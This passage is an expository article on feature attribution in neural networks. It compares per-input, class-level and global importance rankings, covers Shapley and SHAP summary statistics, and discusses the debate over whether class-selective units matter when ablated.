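# Sample-Specific and Global Feature Attribution in Neural Networks

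## What it means for a feature to be important

Feature attribution techniques explain a neural network by scoring each part of its input, or each unit inside it, for how much it contributes to what the network does. Researchers want these scores because nobody can understand a trained network by reading through its arithmetic, and because a network can reach high accuracy for bad reasons. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, recall a known case from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection in which about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a watermark that classifiers learned to rely on.

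Inception-v3 is a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. It passes an image's pixels through layers of filters (small pattern detectors that each slide across the whole image) and produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. If the network correctly labels a photograph "zebra", someone who wants to know why could be asking which features mattered for that photograph, which matter for the class "zebra", or which matter for the model across all 1,000 classes. The answers can differ. A patch of dry grass might decide the prediction for one picture but be irrelevant for most pictures of zebras, while a filter that responds to diagonal stripes may matter a great deal for zebras and very little for police vans.

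A *feature* is the item being ranked, which can be a pixel or image region, a hidden unit such as a filter, or a concept found in the network's activations. An *attribution score* quantifies how much a feature contributes to a stated output or performance measure. The *input set* is the collection of inputs used to compute the ranking.

*Per-input attribution*, which many papers call local or sample-specific, has an input set of one. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input and an output class and returns one number per input feature. For an image, people usually draw the result as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. *Class-level attribution* covers inputs of one class, and *global attribution* covers a whole dataset and usually ends in a single ranking.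 Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, write the global version as an average of the per-input one. If $\Phi(f,x,c)$ is the attribution for model $f$, input $x$ and class $c$, and $\hat y(x)$ is the class that the model predicts, then

$$\Phi^{\text{glob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\Phi(f,x,\hat y(x))\big].$$

Attribution methods can score pixels in the input image or hidden units in the network. The score measures how much the pixel or unit contributes to the model's output, but a high score for a hidden unit doesn't show what the unit detects. Either kind of score can be per-input, class-level or global.

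### Three families of score

Gradient-based scores measure sensitivity. Write $z_c(x)$ for the network's raw score for class $c$, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The simplest gradient score for pixel $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_u},$$

the rate at which the zebra score changes as that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel at once, so it is cheap. It describes only tiny changes around the actual image, however. A common refinement, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$ such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the result by $x_u-x'_u$. The scores then add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference, a property called completeness.

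Ablation scores come from switching a feature off. If $N$ is the set of all features and $V(S)$ is the model's performance when only the features in $S$ are active, the score is

$$V(N)-V(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Switching off pixels means painting over a region with a neutral value. For units, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) fixes a filter's output at its average over a set of validation images and leaves all other weights unchanged. The filter then passes on no information about the particular image, but later layers still receive its average signal, which they would lose if the output were set to zero.

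The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is performance. With $n$ features in total,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to a group $S$ already active. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive in random order, so $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of $i$ over all orders. Shapley showed that only this formula meets four conditions: the scores sum to the total payoff, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the formula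 runs over every subset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final scoring layer, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from randomly sampled orders.

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the families differ. Sarpong and Commey use $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1) to show how much the scores depend on the reference, the values that stand for "absent". The table gives the three kinds of score for their model and for a second one, $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, in which either input alone is sufficient.

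| Model and reference | Gradient | Ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$, reference (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| $x_1x_2$, reference (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, reference (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

In the first row, each input is indispensable, so ablation credits each with the whole output and the scores add up to twice the output. The second row has the same model and prediction, but the comparison point already contains $x_1$, so all the credit goes to $x_2$. In the third row, the two inputs are redundant. Removing either one changes nothing, and the gradient and ablation scores are zero for both inputs, even though together they determine the output. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things, so calling a feature "important" is meaningless without specifying which measure is meant.

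### What the model uses and what the data contain

A feature can be informative about the answer even if a given model doesn't use it. Gevaert and colleagues call attribution model-centric when it concerns the features a specific model depends on, and data-centric when it concerns how informative features are regardless of the model. The two can differ because a model can use only some of the informative features, or can overfit to features that carry no real information.

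Shapley values can measure either kind of importance, depending on how one fills in the missing features when computing $V(S)$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values for all five variables in two ways. The "interventional" way fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and it gave BMI a value of exactly zero. The "observational" way fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, and it gave BMI some credit because BMI helps predict waist circumference, which the model uses.

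*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this behaviour as a defect and faults SAGE, a widely used global Shapley method, for it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), who introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, acknowledge the behaviour and consider it desirable in some cases. Chen and colleagues argue that it depends on the task, and their experiments support this. For loan applicants who want to lower the default risk that a bank's model assigns them, changing the features ranked highest by interventional scores worked far better than changing those ranked highest by observational scores. But the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes when the task was to find 40 causal genes among 1,000 in data with a simulated drug response.

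The interventional reading is the natural one for explaining a particular trained network, as Chen and colleagues say. Its drawback is that filling in features independently can produce inputs that could never occur, such as a very large waist with a very low BMI, and the model's output on those may be arbitrary. If one instead deletes a feature and trains a new model without it, the new model can find substitutes, and Gevaert and colleagues argue that such a test no longer measures the original model. This is less of a problem for hidden units, because a filter exists only within its model.

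### Why heatmaps do not simply average

In a table of patient records, the "age" column means age in every row, so its scores can be averaged across patients to measure its overall importance. A pixel position in a photograph has no such fixed meaning. The pixel 80 rows down and 80 across may show an ear in one zebra picture, grass in the next and sky in a third, so averaging a hundred heatmaps pixel by pixel mostly shows where photographers tend to place the animal.

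The exceptions are datasets in which position has a fixed meaning. MNIST contains small, centred images of handwritten digits, so Covert and colleagues could compute one global score per pixel and get a plausible map, with high importance in the central region. Position has no such fixed meaning in ordinary photographs. Hinns and Martens point out that even methods that cluster heatmaps tend to group them by position. If a watermark can appear in any corner, such a method will probably return a separate cluster for each corner, without identifying them as the same watermark.

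In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) note that heatmap values are meant for comparing pixels within one image, so a value of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in two different images. Methods with the completeness property reduce this problem because each image's scores sum to a known quantity. For other methods, Pfau and colleagues normalise the values or use only the ranks of pixels within each image.

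The usual way out is to average over something that keeps its identity from image to image. One such thing is a labelled segment. If $M_i$ is the set of pixels that show segment $i$ in a given image and $A$ is the heatmap, the segment's score is

$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{u\in M_i}A(u),$$

and this can be averaged over images wherever the segment happens to sit. Pfau and colleagues did it for one segment, the surgeon's ink that appears in many clinical photographs of skin lesions, to see whether a diagnostic network was treating ink as a sign of disease. Hinns and Martens extended the idea to a list of named parts. For the zebra class they took 100 ImageNet photographs, had a segmentation model look for twelve characteristic parts in each, and ranked the parts by their average heat. The result is a class-level ranking that a person can read. It can only contain parts that someone thought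 to name and that the segmentation model managed to find.

Hidden units are the other main option, and they need no labels. A filter that responds to stripes is the same filter wherever the stripes appear. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps, using VGG16 (another ImageNet classifier) and five randomly chosen classes. They switched features off from most to least influential and recorded how fast the score for the predicted class fell. They ranked the features either separately for each image or once per class, using the class average. For units in a late layer, the shared ranking did almost as well as the individual ones. For pixels, it did clearly worse. They scored the pixels with Integrated Gradients and the units with their own gradient measure, so the pixel and unit curves are not strictly comparable.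 Comparing individual and shared rankings within each feature type is still sound, but with only five classes and one network, the result is more an example than evidence of a general rule. Concepts, which are patterns across many units, are a third basis for averaging on the same principle.

### The general form

All of these scores fit one template. Choose a performance measure $V$ and an input set $D$, and score each feature by its effect on $V$ over $D$. Leino and colleagues build the input set into their definition. They cut the network at some layer, so that $h$ turns an image into unit activations $z$ and $g$ turns those activations into the output of interest. The influence of unit $j$ is then

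$$\chi_j=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)}\right],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of inputs. Their own examples of $P$ are a single image, the images of cats, and all the images in a dataset. The formula stays the same throughout.

Ablation and Shapley scores behave the same way whenever $V$ is itself an average over inputs, as accuracy and the usual loss functions are. In that case

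$$\phi_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\phi_i(\{x\}).$$

For ablation this follows from arithmetic, and for Shapley values it follows from the condition about sums of games. Covert and colleagues derive SAGE's global scores this way, as the expectation of per-input Shapley values. Ghorbani and Zou mention that this would let several hospitals each score a network's units on their own patients and pool the scores without sharing data. With $V$ held fixed, then, per-input, class-level and global rankings differ only in $D$.

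In practice people often change $V$ too. A heatmap for one photograph normally explains the raw class score, since accuracy on a single image is just 0 or 1, while a global ranking of units normally explains accuracy or loss. Two such rankings can therefore disagree because of the measure rather than the images. In their class-level work, Ghorbani and Zou keep the measure the same and change only the input set. They rank the filters of Inception-v3 once by overall accuracy and again by recall on a single class such as "zebra". Recall is the share of true zebra photographs that the network labels correctly, which is accuracy with the input set restricted to zebras. Ranking by recall cannot identify a filter whose main effect is to make the network label horses as zebras, because the set contains no horses.

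Choosing which output to explain is therefore separate from choosing the input set, and "class-level" sometimes refers to the output. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a heatmap that explains why a picture counts as a husky, and "group-level" for one that explains why it counts as a dog. Both heatmaps describe a single photograph, so both are per-input attributions.

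## How averaging produces a single ranking

Running a per-input attribution method over many inputs produces a table with one row per input and one column per feature. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 and 25,000 images, the table would have about 430 million entries. Getting a single ranking requires a rule that reduces each column to one number, which is then used to sort the features. Most global methods use an average, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out, but they don't all average the same quantity, and the choice of quantity can reverse a ranking.

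### Four ways to summarise a column

Let $a_{ij}$ be the score of feature $j$ on input $i$, with $n$ inputs in total. Four common summaries of column $j$ are

$$\text{mean absolute value}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_{ij}|,\qquad \text{signed mean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{ij},$$

$$\text{root mean square}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{ij}^2},\qquad \text{range}=\max_i a_{ij}-\min_i a_{ij}.$$

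The mean absolute value is the usual default. SHAP, a popular method and software package, estimates Shapley values for single predictions. The documentation for its bar plot defines a feature's global importance as the mean absolute value of that feature's estimates over the samples the user supplies.

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, used the root mean square of gradients instead, so that positive and negative values would not cancel. One of their test functions contained the terms $\cos(X_1)$ and $\sin(X_2)$, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The slope of the cosine term is positive as often as it is negative, so its signed mean is zero, even though $X_1$ affects the output. The root mean square of its slope is about 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the sine term. In the network they fitted to this function, the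 two inputs were about equally important.

The signed mean's one advantage over the mean absolute value is that it preserves completeness, meaning that the features' signed means add up to the average difference between the output and the reference output.

For Shapley values of a model's output, however, the signed mean over a whole dataset is nearly useless. These values measure how far each feature moves a prediction away from the average prediction, and departures from an average cancel out. The signed mean is exactly zero for every feature when missing features are filled in the "observational" way, and also when they are filled in the "interventional" way if the features are independent. A signed mean is more informative over a single class, or when the scores measure accuracy or loss, because a positive score then means the feature helps.

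### The same table, ranked four ways

Suppose a method scores three features on 100 images, 90 of class A and 10 of class B. Feature 1 scores 0.3 on every image. Feature 2 scores 0 on every class A image and 2.0 on every class B image. Feature 3 scores +0.5 on half of each class and −0.5 on the other half.

Feature 1's score never varies, so its range is 0 and the other three summaries are all 0.3. For Feature 2, ten scores of 2.0 add up to 20, and dividing by 100 gives 0.2 for both the mean absolute value and the signed mean. Its squared scores add up to 40, so the mean square is 0.4 and the root mean square is 0.63. For Feature 3, every absolute value is 0.5, but the 50 positive scores cancel the 50 negative ones, so the signed mean is 0.

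| Summary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value, all images | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Signed mean, all images | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Root mean square, all images | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Range, all images | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Mean absolute value, class A only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Mean absolute value, class B only | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2, 3, 1 |

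Each feature ranks first under one rule and last under another. The mean absolute value ranks Feature 2 last, although no feature matters more for class B. This happens because averaging gives a low rank to features that are decisive in only a few images. The mean absolute value ranking for all 100 images is also the same as the ranking for class A, because larger classes count for more in the average. The signed mean ranks Feature 3 last because its positive and negative values cancel.

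### What the summaries lose

A feature's average score is the share of images it affects multiplied by its average effect on those images. Feature 2 has a large effect on a tenth of the images, so it ties with a feature that scores 0.2 on every image. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends plotting every individual score for this reason. In its model of mortality risk, many medical test results had long tails of high scores, so a test with low global importance could still be extremely important for a few people. The default order in SHAP's *beeswarm plot* favours broad average impact over rare, large impacts, and the plot's documentation suggests sorting by the maximum absolute value to find features with rare, large impacts.

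*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in two models. One used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a long-running American health survey, to predict a person's risk of dying. For each model, they ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, range, "typical range" and "frequency in the top three". The typical range is the 95th percentile of a feature's scores minus the 5th, which discards extreme outliers. The frequency in the top three is the share of data points on which a feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

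Age ranked first by mean absolute value in both models, but the order of the features below it depended on the summary used. In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had atypically large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much smaller mean absolute value (0.43) but was among the top three for 34% of people. In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also had a large typical range. This suggests that the white count matters for a sizeable group of people and the red count perhaps only for a few outliers.

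In the 100-image example, the typical range of Feature 2 is still 2.0 because class B makes up a tenth of the images. If class B had only four images, the typical range would drop to 0, but the plain range would stay at 2.0. A top-three count can't distinguish between only three features, but one can count how often each feature comes first. Feature 3 comes first on the 90 class A images, Feature 2 on the 10 class B images, and Feature 1 on none. This count ranks the features 3, 2, 1, the reverse of their order by signed mean.

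Dropping the signs prevents cancellation, but it also removes the direction of the effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that the two can come apart completely. Their example is

$$f=a\,(X_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2])+c\,X_2,$$

where the inputs are independent and $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. A large value of $a$ gives $X_1$ the larger mean absolute SHAP value. But high and low values of $X_1$ affect the output in the same way, so the best straight-line summary of its effect is flat. A reader who sees $X_1$ at the top of the ranking and asks whether more of it raises or lowers the prediction is asking a question with no answer. Kim and colleagues propose printing a regression coefficient beside each importance score, along with measures of how well the regression fits and how stable it is.

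*Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that cancellation can also happen before averaging over inputs. A Shapley value is itself an average of a feature's contributions to the groups of features it might join. Suppose that either of two features alone raises the output by 1, but the two together leave it unchanged. Each feature contributes +1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. No summary of the column can recover this effect, because the entry in the table is already zero.

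People often drop the features at the bottom of a mean-absolute ranking. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can be unsafe even when a feature's score is zero. Interventional SHAP runs the model on mixtures of different data points. In the paper's counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and many of the mixtures fall off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values off the ring so that Feature 1 has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, even though the function's output on the ring depends on Feature 1. They found this contrived function by linear programming, and a trained network is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation. There is also a simple remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing and averaging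 the scores, so that the average includes the mixtures. The paper proves that a small average then does mean the feature can be dropped safely.

In the 100-image example, the ranking depends on class size. If class B makes up a share $p$ of the images, the mean absolute value of Feature 2 is $2p$, so it overtakes Feature 1 when $p$ passes 15% and Feature 3 when $p$ passes 25%. These changes in rank come only from the mix of images, since the network and the per-image scores stay the same.

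Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, studied a real case of this with a neural network that predicted death in hospital from 21 measurements. They used the records of 44,918 patients, of whom 8.8% died. They compared the usual SHAP ranking with rankings that gave deaths and survivals equal weight, both among the patients being explained and among the reference patients who supply the "missing" values. Balancing the reference patients changed the order somewhat, although the most and least important variables mostly kept their places. Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on only the top few variables from each ranking, and the networks that used variables from the balanced ranking separated deaths from survivals better. This is evidence that balancing finds more informative variables, but weaker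 evidence that the balanced ranking describes the original network better, because the test used new networks.

### Scores add up across classes, but ranks do not

The conflict between class A and class B in the example is hidden in the global ranking, but it isn't hidden in the scores. Since Shapley values for accuracy average over inputs, they also average over classes, with each class weighted by its share of the images. If class $c$ has $n_c$ of the $n$ images,

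$$\phi_j(\text{all})=\sum_c\frac{n_c}{n}\,\phi_j(c).$$

If the scores in the example are Shapley values for performance, Feature 2's overall score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. Anyone who has kept the class-level values can therefore compute the global values, or the values for a different mix of classes, without running the network again.

Covert and colleagues' SAGE values also sum to the total reduction in loss that the features bring, compared with always predicting the average, so each value is one feature's share of the model's overall performance. A mean absolute SHAP value is not a share of performance because, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes, its definition uses only the model's predictions, not the true labels. A feature that shifts predictions away from the right answers can rank as high as one that shifts them equally far towards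 the right answers.

This arithmetic does not work for ranks, because class rankings alone do not determine the global ranking. Suppose that Feature 2 scored 6.0 on class B instead of 2.0. By mean absolute value, the ranking would still be 3, 1, 2 within class A and 2, 3, 1 within class B. But the global value of Feature 2 would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, moving it from last place to first in the global ranking.

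In this example, averaging the ranks gives a different order from averaging the scores. With the two classes weighted equally, Features 1, 2 and 3 have average ranks of 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which gives the order 3, 2, 1. Their average scores are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.5, which gives the order 2, 3, 1. The orders differ because the ranks don't reflect how much higher Feature 2 scores than the other features in class B.

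If one feature has a higher mean absolute value than another in every class, it also has a higher one over the whole dataset, because the class weights are the same for both features. A global ranking can therefore reverse one class's order of two features only if those features are not in the same order in every class.

### What developers did with four rankings

Okeson and colleagues also wanted to know whether showing several summaries at once would help the people who use them. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten machine-learning developers, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten relied on rankings by mean absolute value in their work, to check that a model had picked up sensible features, to choose features for closer study and to explain models to colleagues. They knew the method had flaws, and some mentioned unprompted that it neglects rare but influential features.

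Seven of the ten came back for the main study, which took each person about an hour. Three worked with the NHANES model and four with the Adult model. Each person first explored a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual scores, and described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a layperson and how they would debug it. They then answered the same questions with a second notebook, which added the rankings by range, typical range and frequency in the top three.

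Five of the seven people looked for features whose position changed between rankings. One traced the high position of capital gain to outliers in the data. Another chose to examine diastolic blood pressure based on the frequency ranking, and found a group of patients with readings below 20, which are almost certainly missing or mistyped values. Three people looked for features that ranked high in several rankings, which made them more confident that those features were influential. One of these three, who had the Adult model, found that age was such a feature.

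The participants also became less sure that they understood the model, and at least one was even confused about which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped to make people less certain, since they had based their first answers on a handful of top features. The plots in the first notebook already showed the full distribution of scores, but they hadn't made people cautious. Participants complained mainly about time, and one said it would be easy to skip the extra rankings under the usual pressure of work.

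With only seven experienced users, the study is too small to show how common these reactions are. All seven saw the single ranking first, so some of their new doubts and discoveries may have come from taking a second look. The study also didn't test whether their conclusions about the model became more accurate. The bad blood-pressure readings are the most convincing evidence for the extra rankings, because that problem was in the data regardless of what anyone thought of the model.

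### Why a ranking for one input does not measure importance either

If averages lose so much, it might seem safer to rank the features separately for each input. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that such a ranking doesn't answer the question of importance either. Many methods score a feature by comparing its value with a reference value, or baseline. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, the score is

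$$a_{ij}=\beta_j\,(x_{ij}-x'_j),$$

where $x'_j$ is the baseline. This goes to zero as the feature's value approaches the baseline, however large the coefficient is. If the baseline is the average patient, someone with exactly average blood pressure gets a score of zero for blood pressure, even from a model that relies on blood pressure more than on anything else.

Consider a linear model with coefficients of 1 and 0.4 on two independent features that have the same normal distribution. If the baseline is the mean, the feature with the smaller coefficient gets the larger absolute score on about 24% of inputs. On those inputs, the scores correctly describe what moved the prediction away from the baseline, but they don't show which feature the model depends on more.

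Koenen and Wright's simulations separate these two questions. They generated data from known formulas, trained networks on it and compared the attribution scores with the true effects. In one experiment, 12 features had weak, medium or strong effects (coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1), and they trained 200 networks. Methods with an explicit baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, and methods based on Shapley values tracked each feature's true contribution from input to input, but plain gradients did not.

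In another experiment, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. For each of 1,000 test inputs, Koenen and Wright took the 10 features with the largest absolute scores and counted how many of them affected the outcome. Plain gradients had been the worst at measuring contributions, but here they were almost perfect when the effects were linear or the features categorical. This makes sense because the gradient of a linear effect is its coefficient at every input. Methods that compare each input with a single baseline were clearly worse. Methods that average over many baselines did well throughout, and beat plain gradients on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training data. The simulations used independent features without interactions, and fairly small networks on tabular data, so the result may not transfer to image classifiers.

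The baseline also affects global rankings. In another of Koenen and Wright's examples, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both have a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, but $X_1$ has a mean of 0 and $X_2$ a mean of 2. With each feature's mean as the baseline, both have a mean absolute score of about 0.80. With zero as the baseline, the score for $X_2$ rises to about 2.02, making it look two and a half times as important as $X_1$. But averaging solves the problem of inputs near the baseline, since most inputs are not near it. For the two features with coefficients of 1 and 0.4, the mean absolute scores are about 0.80 and 0.32, which have the same order and proportion as the coefficients.

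### When the average is the right summary

Averaging suits some questions, such as which features a model's overall accuracy depends on. To answer that, one should average a performance score over inputs like those the model will receive. If 90% of those inputs belong to class A, a ranking dominated by class A is correct, and balancing the classes would distort it. Averaging suits the choice of which features to drop from a model for the same reason. Horel and colleagues ranked the 23 features of a network that predicted credit-card defaults and kept roughly the top 10, which accounted for 90% of the total importance. Networks trained on only those features had an average test error of 18.5%, against 18.7% with all 23.

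Their ranking also took only half a second to compute for 25,000 customers. LIME, which fits a small linear model around each prediction, took six hours to produce a ranking with four of the same top five features. Both rankings combine scores over the whole dataset, so most of the gap comes from using gradients instead of LIME. But any single list is faster to read than 25,000 separate explanations, and Okeson and colleagues found that developers value this.

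Averaging also reduces noise. In the 100-image example, Feature 1 ranks above Feature 2 by mean absolute value. If images were drawn at random from a large collection with 10% of class B, the two features would switch places in about 26% of samples of 10 images, about 4% of samples of 100 and practically no samples of 1,000. Covert and colleagues prove a similar result for the random sampling used to estimate SAGE values, where the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

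Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared averaged and per-input scores directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They trained small classifiers on these features to tell positive from negative film reviews, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. They then switched features off in the language model and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

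For each of 100 sentences, the test measured how well the size of a feature's score predicted the size of the shift when that feature was switched off. The first comparison used a small neural network as the classifier and counted only the features active in the sentence. The averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.371 with the measured effects, compared with 0.077 for the per-sentence scores. With a linear classifier, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. When inactive features were also counted, the per-sentence scores did better, but mainly because switching off an inactive feature changes nothing and only the per-sentence scores reflect which features are inactive.

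The per-sentence scores captured the direction of the effects better than the averaged scores with both classifiers, though their correlations were low (0.144 and 0.094). Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores using the signed mean. For the linear classifier, this mean equals a feature's weight times the difference between its average over 2,000 test sentences and its average over 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to arbitrary. The averaged score still tends to be larger in magnitude for features with large weights and varied activations, which would explain how it could be informative about importance but useless for direction.

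## Ranking units for all classes and for one class

Averaging over a dataset gives a low rank to features that are decisive for only a few inputs. In 2018, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about the hidden units of image classifiers, mostly because one averaged the damage from ablation over all classes and the other measured it for each class separately.

### The dispute over class-selective units

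Researchers often try to understand a network by looking for units that respond strongly to one kind of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* with an index from neuroscience,

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

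where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then ablated units one at a time, by setting the output to zero, and recorded how much the loss over the whole test set increased.

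Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating a unit caused. In a small network that classified MNIST digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain a network through its highly selective units may be misleading. However, they tested selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result extends to units that respond to a feature such as stripes.

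Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the overall loss of accuracy hides what selective units do. For each unit and each class, they computed the *class accuracy drop*, which is the accuracy on that class's images before the unit is ablated minus the accuracy after. They trained two networks, AlexNet (from 2012) and the later ResNet18, on ImageNet and separately on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They measured the drops on validation images not used in training, 200 per class for Places and 50 per class for ImageNet.

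Their main example is a unit that responds to beds in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". The overall drop can be this small because it averages the changes in 365 classes of equal size. The losses in the two bed-related classes lower that average by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, which is roughly half of the net drop.

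Other units in the layer behaved similarly. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for "waterfall". Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all the classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

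Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most. The two groups agree about the measurements but disagree about which kind of damage makes a unit important.

### How much of the class effect is noise

Zhou and colleagues summarise each unit by its largest drop in accuracy on any class. This biases the result upwards because each of the 365 drops is estimated from 200 images, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate.

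A rough calculation shows how large a drop chance alone can produce. Suppose ablating a unit has no real effect on any class's accuracy but switches 5% of images between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. The measured drop for a class of 200 images would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the largest of 365 such drops would be nearly 5 points on average. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of only 50 images, the same assumption gives a largest drop of about 11 points.

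Noise can't explain the main results on Places, though. Ablating one filter out of 256 would have to change the result on nearly a quarter of all images to produce typical maximum drops of 10 points by chance. Drops of 23 or 50 points are even less likely to be chance. The affected classes also make sense. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds most harms the classification of youth hostels and bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues tested this pattern more systematically by training a simple classifier to predict which class a unit matters to most from what the unit responds to. On units from two networks that the classifier had not seen, it chose the right class out of 365 about 39% of the time. It could not do that well if the most damaged class were usually an accident of sampling.

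The comparison with random units shows only that a class does not collapse whenever a network loses any ten units. Zhou and colleagues searched for the most damaging units and apparently measured the damage on the same validation images. Under the 5% assumption, picking the worst of about 250 units would produce a false drop of more than 4 points at each step, so the search could in principle account for a good part of the 28-point loss. Random units don't correct for this because they were chosen without a search. A fair test would choose the units on one set of images and measure the damage on another.

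A different control in the same paper is more informative about single units. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, which mixes all the units, then set one of the mixed directions to zero and reversed the rotation. Because they took the maximum over the same classes and images, this measurement has much the same upward bias. The real units still had larger maximum drops than the random directions, so the class effect is partly a property of the units themselves.

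### The same test on new images

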